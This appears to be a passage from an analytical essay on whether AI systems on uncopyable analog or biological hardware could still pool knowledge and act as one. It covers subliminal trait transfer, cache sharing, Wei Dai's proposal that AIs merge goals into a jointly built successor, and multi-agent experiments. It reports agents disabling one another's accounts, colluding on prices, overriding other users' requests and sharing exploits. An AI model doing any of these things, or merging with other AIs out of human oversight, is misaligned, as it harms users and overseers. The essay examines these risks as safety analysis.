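Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. Alex Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in a 2025 paper that *Nature* published in 2026. As Tang and colleagues recount, a teacher model with a preference for a certain animal generated data unrelated to animals, such as number sequences. The researchers filtered out explicit references to the animal and trained a student model on the rest. The student still acquired the preference, but mainly when it started from the same weights as the teacher.

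A network with two weights shows why the starting weights matter. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and teacher and student both start with weights of 0.2 and 0.2. Further training changes the teacher's weights to 0.3 and 0.4. Its response to the input (0, 1), which stands for the animal preference, therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The student trains only on (1, 1), where the teacher outputs 0.7 and the student 0.4. Because x₁ and x₂ are equal, training raises both of the student's weights by the same amount, to 0.35. The student now matches the teacher on (1, 1), and its response to (0, 1) has risen from 0.2 to 0.35, three-quarters of the way to the teacher's.

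Another student starts with weights of 0.5 and 0.4. It outputs 0.9 for (1, 1), so the same training lowers both weights by 0.1, and its response to (0, 1) falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Imitation has moved it away from the teacher's preference. In large networks too, if the student and teacher started from the same weights, a small step toward the teacher's outputs also moves the student's weights toward the teacher's, and the student picks up the teacher's other traits.

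Later work has identified some of what carries the traits. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarizes a study in which hiding a few positions in the text from the student removed most of the transfer. These were the positions where teachers with different traits would have predicted different words. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop preferences similar, but not identical, to the teacher's.

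Tang and colleagues tested whether a student must share its teacher's starting weights to pick up its preferences, using small models whose training histories they could compare. A run passed if a student trained on a biased teacher's numbers came to favor the teacher's animal more than every control student did. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of runs passed, and in those runs the median rise in the probability of naming the animal was 35.3 percentage points. With the same starting weights but a different order of training data, 47 per cent passed and the median rise was 6.0 points. With different starting weights and a different order, the figures were 19 per cent and 0.8 points, although one student gained 61.1. Even models with different architectures occasionally picked up each other's preferences.

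A student model can pick up traits from a teacher's numbers even if the two don't share a starting point, but the effect is then usually weak. Some of these students also trained for so long that their general language ability suffered, which may make the transfer look stronger than it would be in practice.

The difference largely disappeared when the student received the teacher's probabilities instead of numbers. The preference then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, with no consistent advantage for teachers and students that came from the same model. This transfer is easier to explain, because a teacher with a preference for bears gives bear-related words slightly higher probabilities in many places, and any student can learn the preference from those probabilities. When the researchers removed animal names from the loss, almost nothing passed from a model with 160 million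 weights to one with 410 million.

The hidden channel would probably be weak between analog machines that began with different random weights and learned separately, so they would be less likely than digital copies to pick up one another's quirks by accident. They would still pick up any preference that showed in the text or the probabilities, as goals that shape a machine's behavior tend to do. The outcome is harder to predict for analog chips that all received the same digital weights at the factory. Their effective weights would differ slightly from the start, and nobody knows how large a difference would stop the effect. The drop from 35.3 to 6.0 points suggests that separate learning after a common start would weaken it considerably.

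### Exchanging internal representations

Models can also share the intermediate results they compute between input and output. While a language model reads a text, it stores lists of numbers for each word at every layer and uses them when it writes the next word. This store is called the key-value (KV) cache, and it contains much more information than the words the model writes.

Fu, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Cache-to-Cache*, trained a small network, called a fuser, to translate one model's cache into a form another model can use. Both models read the same question. The fuser combines the two caches, and the second model answers from the result. Neither model's weights change. The researchers trained fusers on 500,000 examples and tried pairs of models from different families, with models ranging from about half a billion to 14 billion weights.

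On average, the combined system was 6.4 to 14.2 per cent more accurate than the individual models. It was also about 3.1 to 5.4 per cent more accurate than a pair that communicated in text, and 2.5 times as fast. Nearly all the time saved comes from the first model not having to write out its analysis. In one pairing of two very small models, the text exchange took 1,596 milliseconds per question, including 1,312 for writing the analysis. The cache exchange took 445 milliseconds, including 90 for the fuser.

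This channel works between models with no weights in common, but it has limits. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions. The translated cache covered only part of the range of states the receiving model normally uses, even when the sending model was larger. The exchange also helps the receiving model only with the question at hand, and the benefit is lost once the cache is gone.

It also scales poorly if every pair of models needs its own fuser, because a thousand different models would need up to 999,000 of them, counting each direction separately. A common format would need only 2,000 translators, one into it and one out of it for each model. *On cross-model-family collaboration*, a researcher's account of several such projects, describes an attempt at a common format that converts one model's reasoning into the kind of signal a vision system produces. This is fed into another model's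 visual input, which can accept signals that text could not carry. The essay attributes the shallowness of most exchanges to differences in how model families split text, arrange their weights and represent meaning internally. It calls the gains from another of the projects, which shared training experience between families, "real but modest".

### What carries over to analog machines

All the results above come from digital hardware, but distillation should in principle also work on unique, uncopyable hardware, because its loss function depends only on outputs. Notes on a talk Hinton gave in Toronto in 2025, *Frontiers of AI*, describe teaching as the best way to preserve what a mortal computer knows, with the student adapting the knowledge to itself.

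Noise shouldn't be a serious obstacle. An 8-bit converter can read 256 levels from an analog output. If those levels cover scores from −20 to 0, neighboring levels differ by about 8 per cent in probability, and the lowest level represents a probability of about two in a billion. That is accurate enough for the few likely words that seem to matter most, and averaging repeated readings would help with less likely words.

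The harder part is the student's learning, because no method for training physical networks yet matches backpropagation. Until one does, an analog student would learn slowly from any source, including its own experience, so it would also make discoveries slowly.

Büchel and colleagues retrained Phi-3-mini using a form of distillation, which took about 230 hours. That gives a rough idea of how long it takes to transfer a whole model through outputs. A 400-gigabit link could send 3 billion one-byte weights in 0.06 seconds, about 14 million times faster, which is in line with Hinton's "millions of times". The comparison is crude because the retraining was meant to add tolerance for errors as well as to copy knowledge, and because a student starting from random weights would need far longer.

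Sharing caches would be more awkward than distillation because engineers would have to build readout circuits into each analog chip. A fuser trained on one chip's internal signals might also fail on another chip, or on the same chip after it has drifted.

How much all this limits a group of analog machines depends on how much faster it is to learn something from a teacher than to discover it. Call that factor k. If k is 100, a machine can learn in one hour what took another machine 100 hours to find out. Suppose N machines each divide their time between making discoveries and studying everyone else's, so that all of them end up knowing everything, and no two make the same discovery. Together they then discover

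N × k / (N + k − 1)

times as much as one machine working alone. The table gives some values.

| k | 10 machines | 1,000 machines | 1 million machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 500 | 999 |

A group of any size can learn at most k times as fast as one machine, because as more machines join, each ends up spending nearly all its time studying the others' outputs. Digital copies don't have this limit because adding a finished weight change takes hardly any time, though they do get diminishing returns from extra data. For analog machines, k is unknown and surely varies by subject. It would be high for a proof or a piece of code, which is hard to find but easy to pass on, and low for a skill that takes long practice even with a good teacher.

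Premise 3 therefore holds for the full contents of a large network but fails for selected lessons, which can pass between very different machines in hours or minutes. The ceiling also applies only if every machine has to learn everything. Analog machines could instead specialize, keep shared written notes, and consult one another, as people do.

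## Would AI systems that cannot share weights still act as one?

People who specialize and consult one another usually keep their own goals, and analog machines could do the same. But Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued in *trade or merge?* (2008) that AI systems might combine their goals by agreement. They could do this without access to one another's weights.

### Merging by agreement

Dai begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the ongoing losses that arise when managers and employees pursue their own interests instead of the company's.

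Two AI systems could avoid them by building a third system that pursues a mixture of their goals, and then giving it everything they own. Let U_A and U_B be utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much A or B wants it. The successor maximizes

U = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

where w is A's share of influence (it has nothing to do with the weights in a neural network). The table gives an example.

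| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B | Value to successor if w = 0.5 | Value to successor if w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's favorite plan | 10 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| B's favorite plan | 0 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Compromise | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Conflict | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

With equal influence, the successor chooses the compromise, and A and B each get 7 instead of the 3 they would get from fighting. If A's share of the influence, w, is above 0.7, the successor chooses A's favorite plan. B then gets nothing and would do better to fight, so the two have to bargain over w before they build anything.

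The merger would go roughly like this:

1. A and B exchange proposals until they agree on w and on a design.
2. They build the successor in a place where both can watch every step. If it is a neural network, they can train it from random weights on data that both have approved.
3. They check that it pursues the agreed mixture of goals.
4. They hand over their property and written knowledge, then shut down or work for the successor.

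A's weights never have to be transferred. If A is an analog machine, any knowledge it cannot write down would reach the successor only through distillation. That may be slow, but A could advise the successor in the meantime. Unique hardware would therefore make it harder to combine the two systems' knowledge than to combine their goals.

Dai thinks any society of AI systems may end up merging into a singleton, a single agent with no rivals. Systems that can modify themselves could get the same result by all adopting one utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to verify this. Dai points out that the merging might stop when two groups remain, because nobody would be left to act as the third party.

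A second post, *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), argues that two systems that are rational by the standards of decision theory might refuse to merge into another rational system but agree to merge into an irrational one. Suppose A and B both want an object they can't divide, and both would accept a fair coin toss for it. A successor that maximizes U never strictly prefers the toss. It gives the object to A if w is above 0.5 and to B if w is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5 it is indifferent, so a tiny bribe could tip the decision. A and B could get around this by tossing the coin first and then building a successor that favors the winner.

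### How could the two systems trust the result?

The prisoner's dilemma shows how joint construction can replace trust between the parties. Two players each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Each player is better off cheating whatever the other does, so without a way to enforce an agreement, both end up with 1.

Now suppose a trusted builder offers to make a machine that runs any program A and B agree on, and each can let the machine play on its behalf. They choose a program that cooperates if both have handed over their moves and cheats otherwise. If both hand over their moves, each earns 3. If A keeps its own move, the machine cheats on B's behalf and A earns at most 1, so A has no reason to do this. The scheme works only if the builder is honest or A and B can monitor the construction.

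Monitoring is easier on digital hardware. A and B can compare the successor's files with the agreed version bit by bit and run as many test copies as they like, and what they learn from one copy applies to the rest. With an analog successor, they would have to test the particular machine that will run, and drift or further learning could change it afterward. This may be the biggest obstacle unique hardware poses to a merger of goals, but A and B could avoid it by building their successor on digital chips, if they could get them.

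### Can real AI systems merge this way?

Dai's argument applies most easily to a system with an explicit utility function, which today's models don't have. Whatever goals these models have are spread across billions of weights, along with everything else they have learned. Critics on LessWrong therefore see little more reason to expect merged utility functions from AI systems than from people.

Defenders of the argument reply that AI systems may eventually give themselves explicit goals, because such goals are harder for others to corrupt and easier to bargain over. They add that systems without explicit goals could still agree on what a successor should do and build it, without needing a formula for what each of them wants. The second reply is more persuasive, but it assumes that the two systems can build an AI that reliably has the values they chose, which human developers can't yet do.

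Verification raises a similar difficulty. A neural network's program reveals little about its behavior, so two AI systems that exchanged code would be like two people trying to establish trust by exchanging brain scans. Either could also send false code. Dai answers that A and B need to inspect only the successor, not each other, and can watch it from the start. This deals with false code but doesn't fully solve the problem of opaque networks, because someone can watch every step of a network's training and still not know what goals it has acquired.

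Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI economics and forecasting, argues against a sudden merger because the ability to coordinate is a matter of degree and will grow over time, at different rates in different systems. People would then see power becoming more concentrated and could respond before the harm became extreme. Barnett also expects that when humans hand over control of the world to AI, AI systems will coordinate only modestly better than people do. Law and trade would still be useful to them, since working within a legal system usually takes fewer resources than war, even for the powerful.

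The reply to Barnett's argument is that a gradual process can still end with a single agent. The argument doesn't rule that out, but it implies that the outcome depends on whether people notice the warning signs and act on them.

Dai's later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, explains why merging would matter even if AI systems are peaceful. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested that people could live safely among far more capable robots if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai responds that AI systems able to merge would not need laws among themselves. Dai also warns that safety features could make mergers harder. A corrigible AI, one that lets people shut it down or change it, seemingly couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a competitive advantage, corrigible systems would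 lack it, and so might systems whose hardware makes a successor hard to verify.

### What counts as one AI?

The safety argument assumes that separate analog machines are separate individuals. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on LessWrong, questions whether AI systems have such clear boundaries. The essay is named after Pando, a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trunks that share one root system. Cutting down one trunk leaves the others standing, yet the grove is a single organism, by some estimates the largest on Earth.

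The essay describes several ways to count AI systems, and unique hardware affects them differently.

| What counts as one AI | Example | What unique hardware would change |
|---|---|---|
| A running instance | One conversation with a chatbot | Little, since conversations are already separate |
| A set of weights | Every conversation with the same model | Each chip would become a separate individual |
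| A character | A personality that developers train into several models | Little, if each chip can learn the character |

Counting AI systems by their weights fits Hinton's contrast between mortal and immortal computers, but counting them by character better fits the worry about a single set of goals. *The Pando Problem* suggests that developers with enough data could probably fine-tune a different model to recreate a character with decent fidelity. If so, the same character, with the same goals, could run on a thousand unique chips. One set of weights can also support different characters, such as a helpful one in one conversation and a devious one in another.

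### Would identical copies cooperate?

Two copies of one model are not certain to cooperate. Suppose A plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, with no builder to help, and the two make the same choice with probability p. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. A's expected score is then 3p if it cooperates and p + 5(1 − p), or 5 − 4p, if it cheats. Cooperating therefore gives A the higher expected score only when p is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

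Two digital copies that receive the same input and use no random numbers will always make the same choice, so p is 1. Two analog chips that learned from the same examples might agree 90 per cent of the time. Cooperation would then be worth 2.7 and cheating 1.4. With these payoffs, differences between the chips would have to make them disagree much more often before they lost the reason to cooperate.

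Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Those who favor evidential decision theory accept it, because A's choice is good evidence of what its copy will do. Those who favor causal decision theory reject it, because A's choice has no effect on the copy's, and A earns more by cheating whatever the copy does. AI systems might follow either theory or neither.

A comment on *The Pando Problem* compares copies of an AI model to split-brain patients, whose hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. The hemispheres still mostly work toward the same ends, perhaps because they spent years learning to predict each other. The comment suggests that instances of a model trained to divide up large tasks could acquire similar habits and keep them even when assigned to check one another. This is speculation, but it is one way that past joint training could matter more than a live connection.

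Experiments show that identical weights are not enough to make AI systems act as one. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes how groups of Claude agents behave. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools such as a command line. In one test, the company's researchers started three instances of the same model and told each to convert the same Python program to a different language. At first, none of the instances knew about the others. The researchers watched them for four hours.

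According to the trade-press report *When AI Agents Clash*, the agents took the interference for deliberate obstruction and escalated to tactics such as disabling one another's accounts, in what the researchers called a "multiagent turf war". 冷眸 (2026), in *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, a Chinese account of the study, adds that agents that are better at carrying out tasks can make such conflicts worse, because they lock accounts or stop programs before working out the cause of the conflict.

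The test wasn't a clean version of the copy's dilemma, since the agents didn't know at the start that they faced copies of themselves. Still, it shows that conflicting instructions can keep agents with identical weights from acting as one. Unique hardware would probably have made little difference, because the conflict came from the tasks.

冷眸 reports that agents selling goods in a market came to collude on prices without communicating directly, using only public signals. Analog machines could see the same signals, so they could collude in the same way.

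Agents also have trouble working together when they serve different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in four simulated settings where several users share something, such as a computing budget or a group food order. In all four, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests, and some teams stalled as they grew. A designated leader and clearly stated priorities helped agents that shared a budget, and group orders went better when agents had to read their messages before ordering.

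### Teams of thousands

The largest agent teams of 2026 show how much a group can achieve when its members share a goal. In September, an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, by proving that the equations of fluid flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents working at the same time. They found the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

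The agents worked in groups and could send messages within their own group. Later, the researchers used OpenAI's coding agent Codex to collect the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts for the other groups. In total, the work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens.

That is one message for every 48,000 tokens of output. If the average message had 400 words and each word carried 5 bits, the messages contained about 5.4 billion bits in total. By Hinton's figures, copies of a trillion-weight model exchange almost 200 times as much information each time they average their weight changes. So a group can carry out a very difficult joint project while its members exchange little information and do most of their thinking separately.

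The agents' weights did change during the project, because OpenAI was still training the underlying model and the researchers switched the agents to a further trained version when it became available. OpenAI doesn't report that this training used the agents' work on the problem, so the switch isn't evidence that they pooled their discoveries through their weights. But unique hardware would reduce or remove the advantage of being able to upgrade thousands of agents partway through a job.

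Martin and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) used a simpler arrangement for a different proof. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, they assigned 1,000 agents to write a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. One agent led and the other 999 helped. Each had its own isolated virtual machine with no internet access. The agents shared finished files through Git, a system programmers use to combine their work, and used a database to claim tasks, leave notes and record progress.

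The researchers gave the agents 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof. They named a leader but didn't otherwise tell the agents how to organize themselves. The agents finished in 28.7 hours. The earlier proof had taken dozens of agents and a researcher 11 days, and early attempts at it had failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. Martin and colleagues describe no updates to the agents' weights during the new run. The agents kept their shared knowledge of the project in files and the database, which analog machines could also use.

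Coordination by text has limits. In the Anthropic study, 45 agents with a shared forum looked for security flaws in 15 software projects. 冷眸 reports that they found 266 flaws using about 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using about 6.5 million. Most of that difference came from how widely the groups searched. About half the team's finds were in places where nobody had asked the independent agents to look, and within the same core directories the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. In another test, agents that each held part of the relevant information often failed to combine it. The best groups chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, less often than a single agent with all the information.

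AI systems can also spread dangerous methods through text. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident in which agents carried out an attack using exploits that other agents had shared on a message board.

These cases are strong evidence against premise 4, the claim that machines unable to pool their learning quickly would not form a hive intelligence. Agents can already act together on a large scale through messages and files. But copying still mattered, because every agent started with the abilities of a leading model. Developers could build a team of analog machines by writing one digital model's weights to thousands of chips, with some loss of accuracy. If the machines were mortal in Hinton's full sense, developers would first have to train each one individually.

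### Similar answers from different models

AI systems can also resemble one another without contact. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 language models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. Software represented each response's meaning as a list of numbers and compared the lists, scoring pairs with the same meaning close to 1 and unrelated pairs close to 0. Average similarities between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to advertise a phone case, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases.

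Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that much of this similarity may come simply from answering the same request. Pairs of responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the bottom of the range for similarity between models. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, which the original study treated as a sign of convergence.

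Some of the effect remained, as the original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent of them compared time to a river. Neither study asked people the same questions, so nobody knows whether human writers would have been much more varied. Changing the prompt reliably made the models' responses more diverse, which suggests that the models can produce other ideas but usually don't.

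The models in these studies have different weights, so their similarity doesn't depend on sharing them. Jiang, Chai and colleagues suggest it may come from overlapping training data or models learning from one another's output, but they couldn't establish the cause.

AI systems can be similar without coordinating. Two models that both compare time to a river haven't worked together, and neither would change its answer if the other chose a different metaphor. When agents collude on prices, a change in one agent's price affects what the others charge. Even without coordination, similar goals can add up to a large joint effect. *The Pando Problem* gives the example of European colonizers, who often acted without a common plan but transformed whole continents because they shared assumptions and incentives.

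Similarity can even hinder coordination. Suppose 1,000 agents each have one job to run, and there are ten servers that can handle 100 jobs each. If the agents coordinate, they will spread themselves evenly, but if they reason identically and can't communicate, they may all choose the same server, leaving 900 jobs waiting. According to 冷眸, Anthropic's researchers saw similar congestion among agents built on the same model. Small differences between analog chips might help by leading some agents to choose another server.

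## Is advanced AI likely to move to hardware that cannot be copied?

Differences between analog chips will matter only if developers build advanced AI on them. The main reason to do so is to save energy. *Physical Foundation Models* puts the power demand from AI in data centers at 44 gigawatts worldwide, rising to more than 150 gigawatts by 2030, with construction costs above $5 trillion. Analog chips could reduce that demand, but most of the companies that make them do not want to give up the ability to copy a model from one chip to another.

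### Why moving weights costs energy

A conventional digital chip uses energy to fetch a weight from memory and then more energy to multiply by it. If each fetch serves B calculations, the energy per multiplication is

e_multiply + e_fetch / B

Suppose fetching a weight takes 100 times as much energy as multiplying by it. A laptop serving one user has to fetch every weight again for each token, so fetching takes 99 per cent of the energy. A data center can process 1,000 users' requests together and use each fetched weight 1,000 times, which cuts the share to about 9 per cent. A crossbar doesn't need to fetch weights because they stay in the devices that do the multiplying. Avoiding those fetches saves a larger share of the energy in small devices than in the data centers that run the largest models.

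Language models also have to fetch a separate key-value cache, a temporary store of intermediate results, for each user. Ulmann and colleagues describe a proposed analog design that calculates inside the memory holding the cache. It would use up to 10,000 times less energy than a GPU, the type of digital chip that runs most AI, and produce text similar in quality to GPT-2's. But the cache holds only the current conversation, so this design would not tie a model's learned knowledge to one chip.

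### Energy per operation

Engineers usually state a chip's efficiency in trillions of operations per second per watt. A chip with an efficiency of 1 trillion operations per second per watt uses 1,000 femtojoules per operation (a femtojoule is a millionth of a billionth of a joule). The table converts figures to femtojoules per operation from *3D-NAND-CIM*, which describes a flash-memory prototype from IBM and Micron, and from Peddie's *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (2026).

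| Chip | Weights it holds | Femtojoules per operation | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM and Micron flash prototype, 2026 | 24 million | 238 | Analog array and its supporting circuits |
| Flash chip, 2022 | 76 million | 192 | Analog array and its supporting circuits |
| Two phase-change chips, 2023 | 8.5 million and 4 million | 50 and 102 | Analog array and its supporting circuits |
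| Resistive-memory chip, 2025 | 64,000 | 48 | Analog array and its supporting circuits |
| Digital in-memory chip, 2026 | 128,000 | 16 | Digital array, without reloading weights |
| EnCharge EN100 card | Separate 32-gigabyte memory | 41 | Whole card, from the maker's ratings |

The digital array uses a third as much energy as the best of the analog arrays. It also multiplies by exact 8-bit weights, while the errors in the IBM and Micron prototype are about as large as those from rounding weights to 3 bits. The prototype can store more weights, though. It ran an image-recognition network with 11 million weights, which the digital array could run only by reloading its memory more than 80 times. Software handled every step except the multiplications by stored weights. The prototype scored 0.43 percentage points below the software version on a test with ten categories and 3.23 points below it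 on one with 100.

The EN100 figure is the only one here that covers a complete product. EnCharge's chief executive, Naveen Verma, says published chips achieve 150 trillion operations per second per watt for multiplication alone, or 6.7 femtojoules per operation. The whole card achieves about 24 trillion, so if its analog circuits are as efficient as those chips, about five-sixths of its power goes to memory, data movement and control. Verma says 150 trillion is 15 to 30 times better than digital chips, which implies 5 to 10 trillion for digital. The whole card would then be 2.4 to 5 times as efficient as digital chips, but EnCharge has not published the tests needed to confirm this.

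The EN100 card may still have to fetch weights from separate memory. Peddie calculates that if it does, it can produce at most about 10 tokens per second with a 7-billion-weight model. At two operations per weight, that uses less than 0.1 per cent of the 200 trillion operations per second the card can perform, so with a single user its efficient analog circuits would be idle nearly all the time.

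### What conversion costs

Analog chips need converters to turn the current from each column back into digital numbers. These converters can use more energy and space than the analog computation itself, a problem Ulmann and colleagues call the "ADC wall", after analog-to-digital converters. One conversion serves every device in a column. If a conversion uses 2,000 times as much energy as one analog multiplication, a column of 512 devices spends about 80 per cent of its energy on conversion. A longer column spreads that energy over more multiplications, but its output covers a wider range, so the converter needs more levels to keep the same precision. In the IBM and Micron prototype, the converters and other supporting circuits take up about 5 square millimeters, 20 times the area of the memory they serve.

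The parts of the network that need digital hardware also limit the energy saving. Taner Ozcelik, chief executive of the analog chip company Mythic, told Harold (2026), in *Mythic and Videantis*, that multiplying matrices is 95 per cent of the problem. A digital processor has to do the rest. If energy use divides the same way and the digital part doesn't improve, making the analog part 100 times more efficient cuts the total by a factor of only 17. If the analog part used no energy at all, the total would fall by a factor of 20. The interview mentions a possible hundredfold improvement over GPUs, which would also require a far more efficient digital part. Mythic has therefore formed a partnership with Videantis, which designs digital processors.

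Designers could save more energy by keeping signals analog through the whole network and converting only the final output. The network would then have to tolerate errors that build up from layer to layer. It would also be harder to extract what a chip has learned, because the chip would lose its internal readout points. In this case, the pressure to save energy favors hardware that resists copying, although a manufacturer could still write the same weights to every chip.

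### Why learning on the chip is harder still

No one has come close to training a large model on physical analog hardware. *Making Analog Training Scale* surveys experiments in which analog devices held all of a network's main weights. The largest one on physical hardware, from 2018, used a network with 205,000 weights. Every larger experiment was a simulation, including the paper's own, which used a model with 123.5 million weights. Kimi K2, a large language model, has about 5 million times as many weights as the 2018 network.

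One reason is that training depends on small differences between large numbers. If one example should change a weight by +10.0 and another by −9.9, the correct total is +0.1, and a 1 per cent error in the first number is as large as that total. The design in *Making Analog Training Scale* therefore uses analog arrays for the large multiplications but computes and adds up the gradients digitally. In simulations, using ten times as many weights cut the model's prediction error by about 41 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for digital training. The digital models were still better at every size.

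If this works on physical chips, it will remove a major obstacle to analog learning. But it will also weaken the safety argument, because each chip will produce its weight changes as ordinary digital numbers. Chips that began with the same weights could exchange and average these numbers, much as digital copies do. The researchers did not test this, and differences between the chips might limit how well the sharing worked.

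### What companies have built

The largest programmable analog chips hold fewer than 100 million weights, according to *Physical Foundation Models*. A trillion-weight model would need more than 13,000 chips that hold 76 million weights each. Most work on analog language models relies on simulation. Li and colleagues adapted an 8-billion-weight model but left tests on physical chips to future work.

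Mythic lists four products and says customers have deployed its technology. EnCharge announced the EN100 in May 2025, but by November 2026 it had published no shipment numbers, price or benchmarks. Another company, Unconventional AI, wants to run AI on about a thousandth of the energy today's machines need. Its *Introducing Un-0* (2026) presents an image generator based on coupled oscillators, which influence one another's rhythms. So far the oscillators exist only in simulation, and anyone can download the weights.

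Taalas has already made a digital chip much more efficient by giving up flexibility. Its HC1 chip has Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B permanently built in. The chip reportedly runs the model about ten times as fast as GPUs do, with about a tenth of the power. The chip's owner can't replace the model, but Taalas can manufacture as many identical chips as it likes.

The table shows where each system keeps what it has learned.

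| System | Status in late 2026 | Where the learned knowledge is |
|---|---|---|
| Mythic's processors | Deployed, according to the company | Flash cells that hold a trained model's weights |
| EnCharge EN100 | Announced, with early access | Probably digital memory on the card |
| IBM and Micron prototype | Laboratory chip | Flash cells, written after training in software |
| Un-0 | Simulation | A file anyone can download |
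| Taalas HC1 | Unveiled | Wiring that is the same in every chip |
| Cortical Labs CL1 | On sale | Living neurons, different in every unit |

The first five do not support the argument from unique hardware. Several of them compute with physical quantities, but their knowledge exists elsewhere or is identical in every unit. Only the CL1 contains learned knowledge that exists nowhere else.

### Computers made of living neurons

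The CL1, made by Cortical Labs in Melbourne, is mortal in Hinton's full sense. It uses human neurons grown directly on a silicon chip. When the neurons die, whatever they have learned is lost, and nobody knows how to write one culture's connections into another. Each unit holds about 200,000 neurons and keeps them alive for six months, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026). Cortical Labs says that neurons it grew in 2021 taught themselves to play Pong. Customers can buy a CL1 for $35,000, according to TechSpot's *This $35,000 computer made of living human neurons can run Doom*, or rent time on one over the internet.

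In August 2026, the National University of Singapore's medical school and two companies switched on a rack of 20 CL1 units, which compute with living neurons. A site in Melbourne runs 120. The partners present the technology as a way to expand AI with less electricity, but *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) notes that their announcement contains no energy figures. Cortical Labs says each unit uses about 25 watts, or 125 microwatts per neuron. A human brain runs about 86 billion neurons on roughly 20 watts, so the CL1 uses about half a million times as much power per neuron. Much of that power probably goes to electronics and life support, whose power use might not grow in proportion to the number of cells.

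The Singapore rack has about 4 million neurons, roughly as many as four honeybees. Ulmann and colleagues expect biological computing to remain specialized for jobs in living systems, such as sensing chemicals or controlling a therapy. Biological computers show that uncopyable hardware can reach the market, but they are very unlikely to be the basis for advanced AI in the near future.

### What a developer would give up

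A developer whose machines can't be copied has to teach each one separately. It can't combine weight changes from thousands of machines, restore a failed machine from a backup, or send an improvement to every customer at once, all of which a competitor with copyable machines can do.

Customers also want products that behave alike. Videantis told Harold that more than 30 million cars use a rearview camera based on its technology, and that developing the camera to an automotive safety standard took two years. No manufacturer could repeat that work for 30 million cameras that had each learned something different. EnCharge likewise promises that its chips work with software the same way GPUs do.

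Uncopyable hardware makes more sense where machines can't communicate or must adapt to local conditions. EnCharge works with the US military on battery-powered systems with limited network access, and a robot in those conditions might benefit from learning on its own chip. Starting every robot with the same weights would still be cheaper, so only each robot's later learning would be unique.

### How large would the energy saving have to be?

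Suppose a digital developer trains a model once at cost T and runs it on N machines, each of which uses electricity worth E over its lifetime. A rival's analog machines use s times less electricity, but each costs L to teach. If the hardware costs the same, the rival spends less only when

L < E × (1 − 1/s) + T/N

Let T be $100 million and N be 10,000. A machine that draws 10 kilowatts for five years uses about $35,000 of electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour.

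| Energy saving (s) | Most the rival can spend on teaching each machine |
|---|---|
| 2 times | $27,500 |
| 10 times | $41,500 |
| 1,000 times | $45,000 |

Raising the energy saving from tenfold to a thousandfold adds only about $3,500, because the saving on a machine can't exceed its electricity bill. Even with free electricity, the rival would have to teach each machine for about 1/2,200 of what the digital developer spent on training. In this case, better energy efficiency can't make up for the loss of copying unless the rival also finds a far cheaper way to teach.

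The result changes if each machine is enormous. Suppose teaching an analog machine also costs $100 million, the energy saving is tenfold, and the T/N term is small enough to ignore. The electricity saved would then pay for the teaching if the digital alternative drew at least about 32 megawatts, as much as a large data center. So if economics ever favored uncopyable AI, it might favor a few giant machines over many separate individuals. Each machine's owner would also risk losing $100 million worth of learning in one failure.

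Electricity is a fairly small part of the cost of AI. The projected increase of 106 gigawatts would use about $74 billion of electricity a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $370 billion over five years, compared with more than $5 trillion for construction. This comparison understates the appeal of efficient chips, because they also need less cooling and fewer power connections. Where a site can't get more power, chips that are ten times as efficient would let a company run ten times as many machines. Those machines could do more work, but if they had to learn from one another's outputs, adding more would eventually do little to speed up their learning.

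Developers can get most of the saving without giving up copying by writing one digitally trained model to every chip. This keeps L low and leaves a master copy. It will probably suit most developers better than hardware whose knowledge exists on only one chip.

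## Could digital chips be made to resist copying and pooling?

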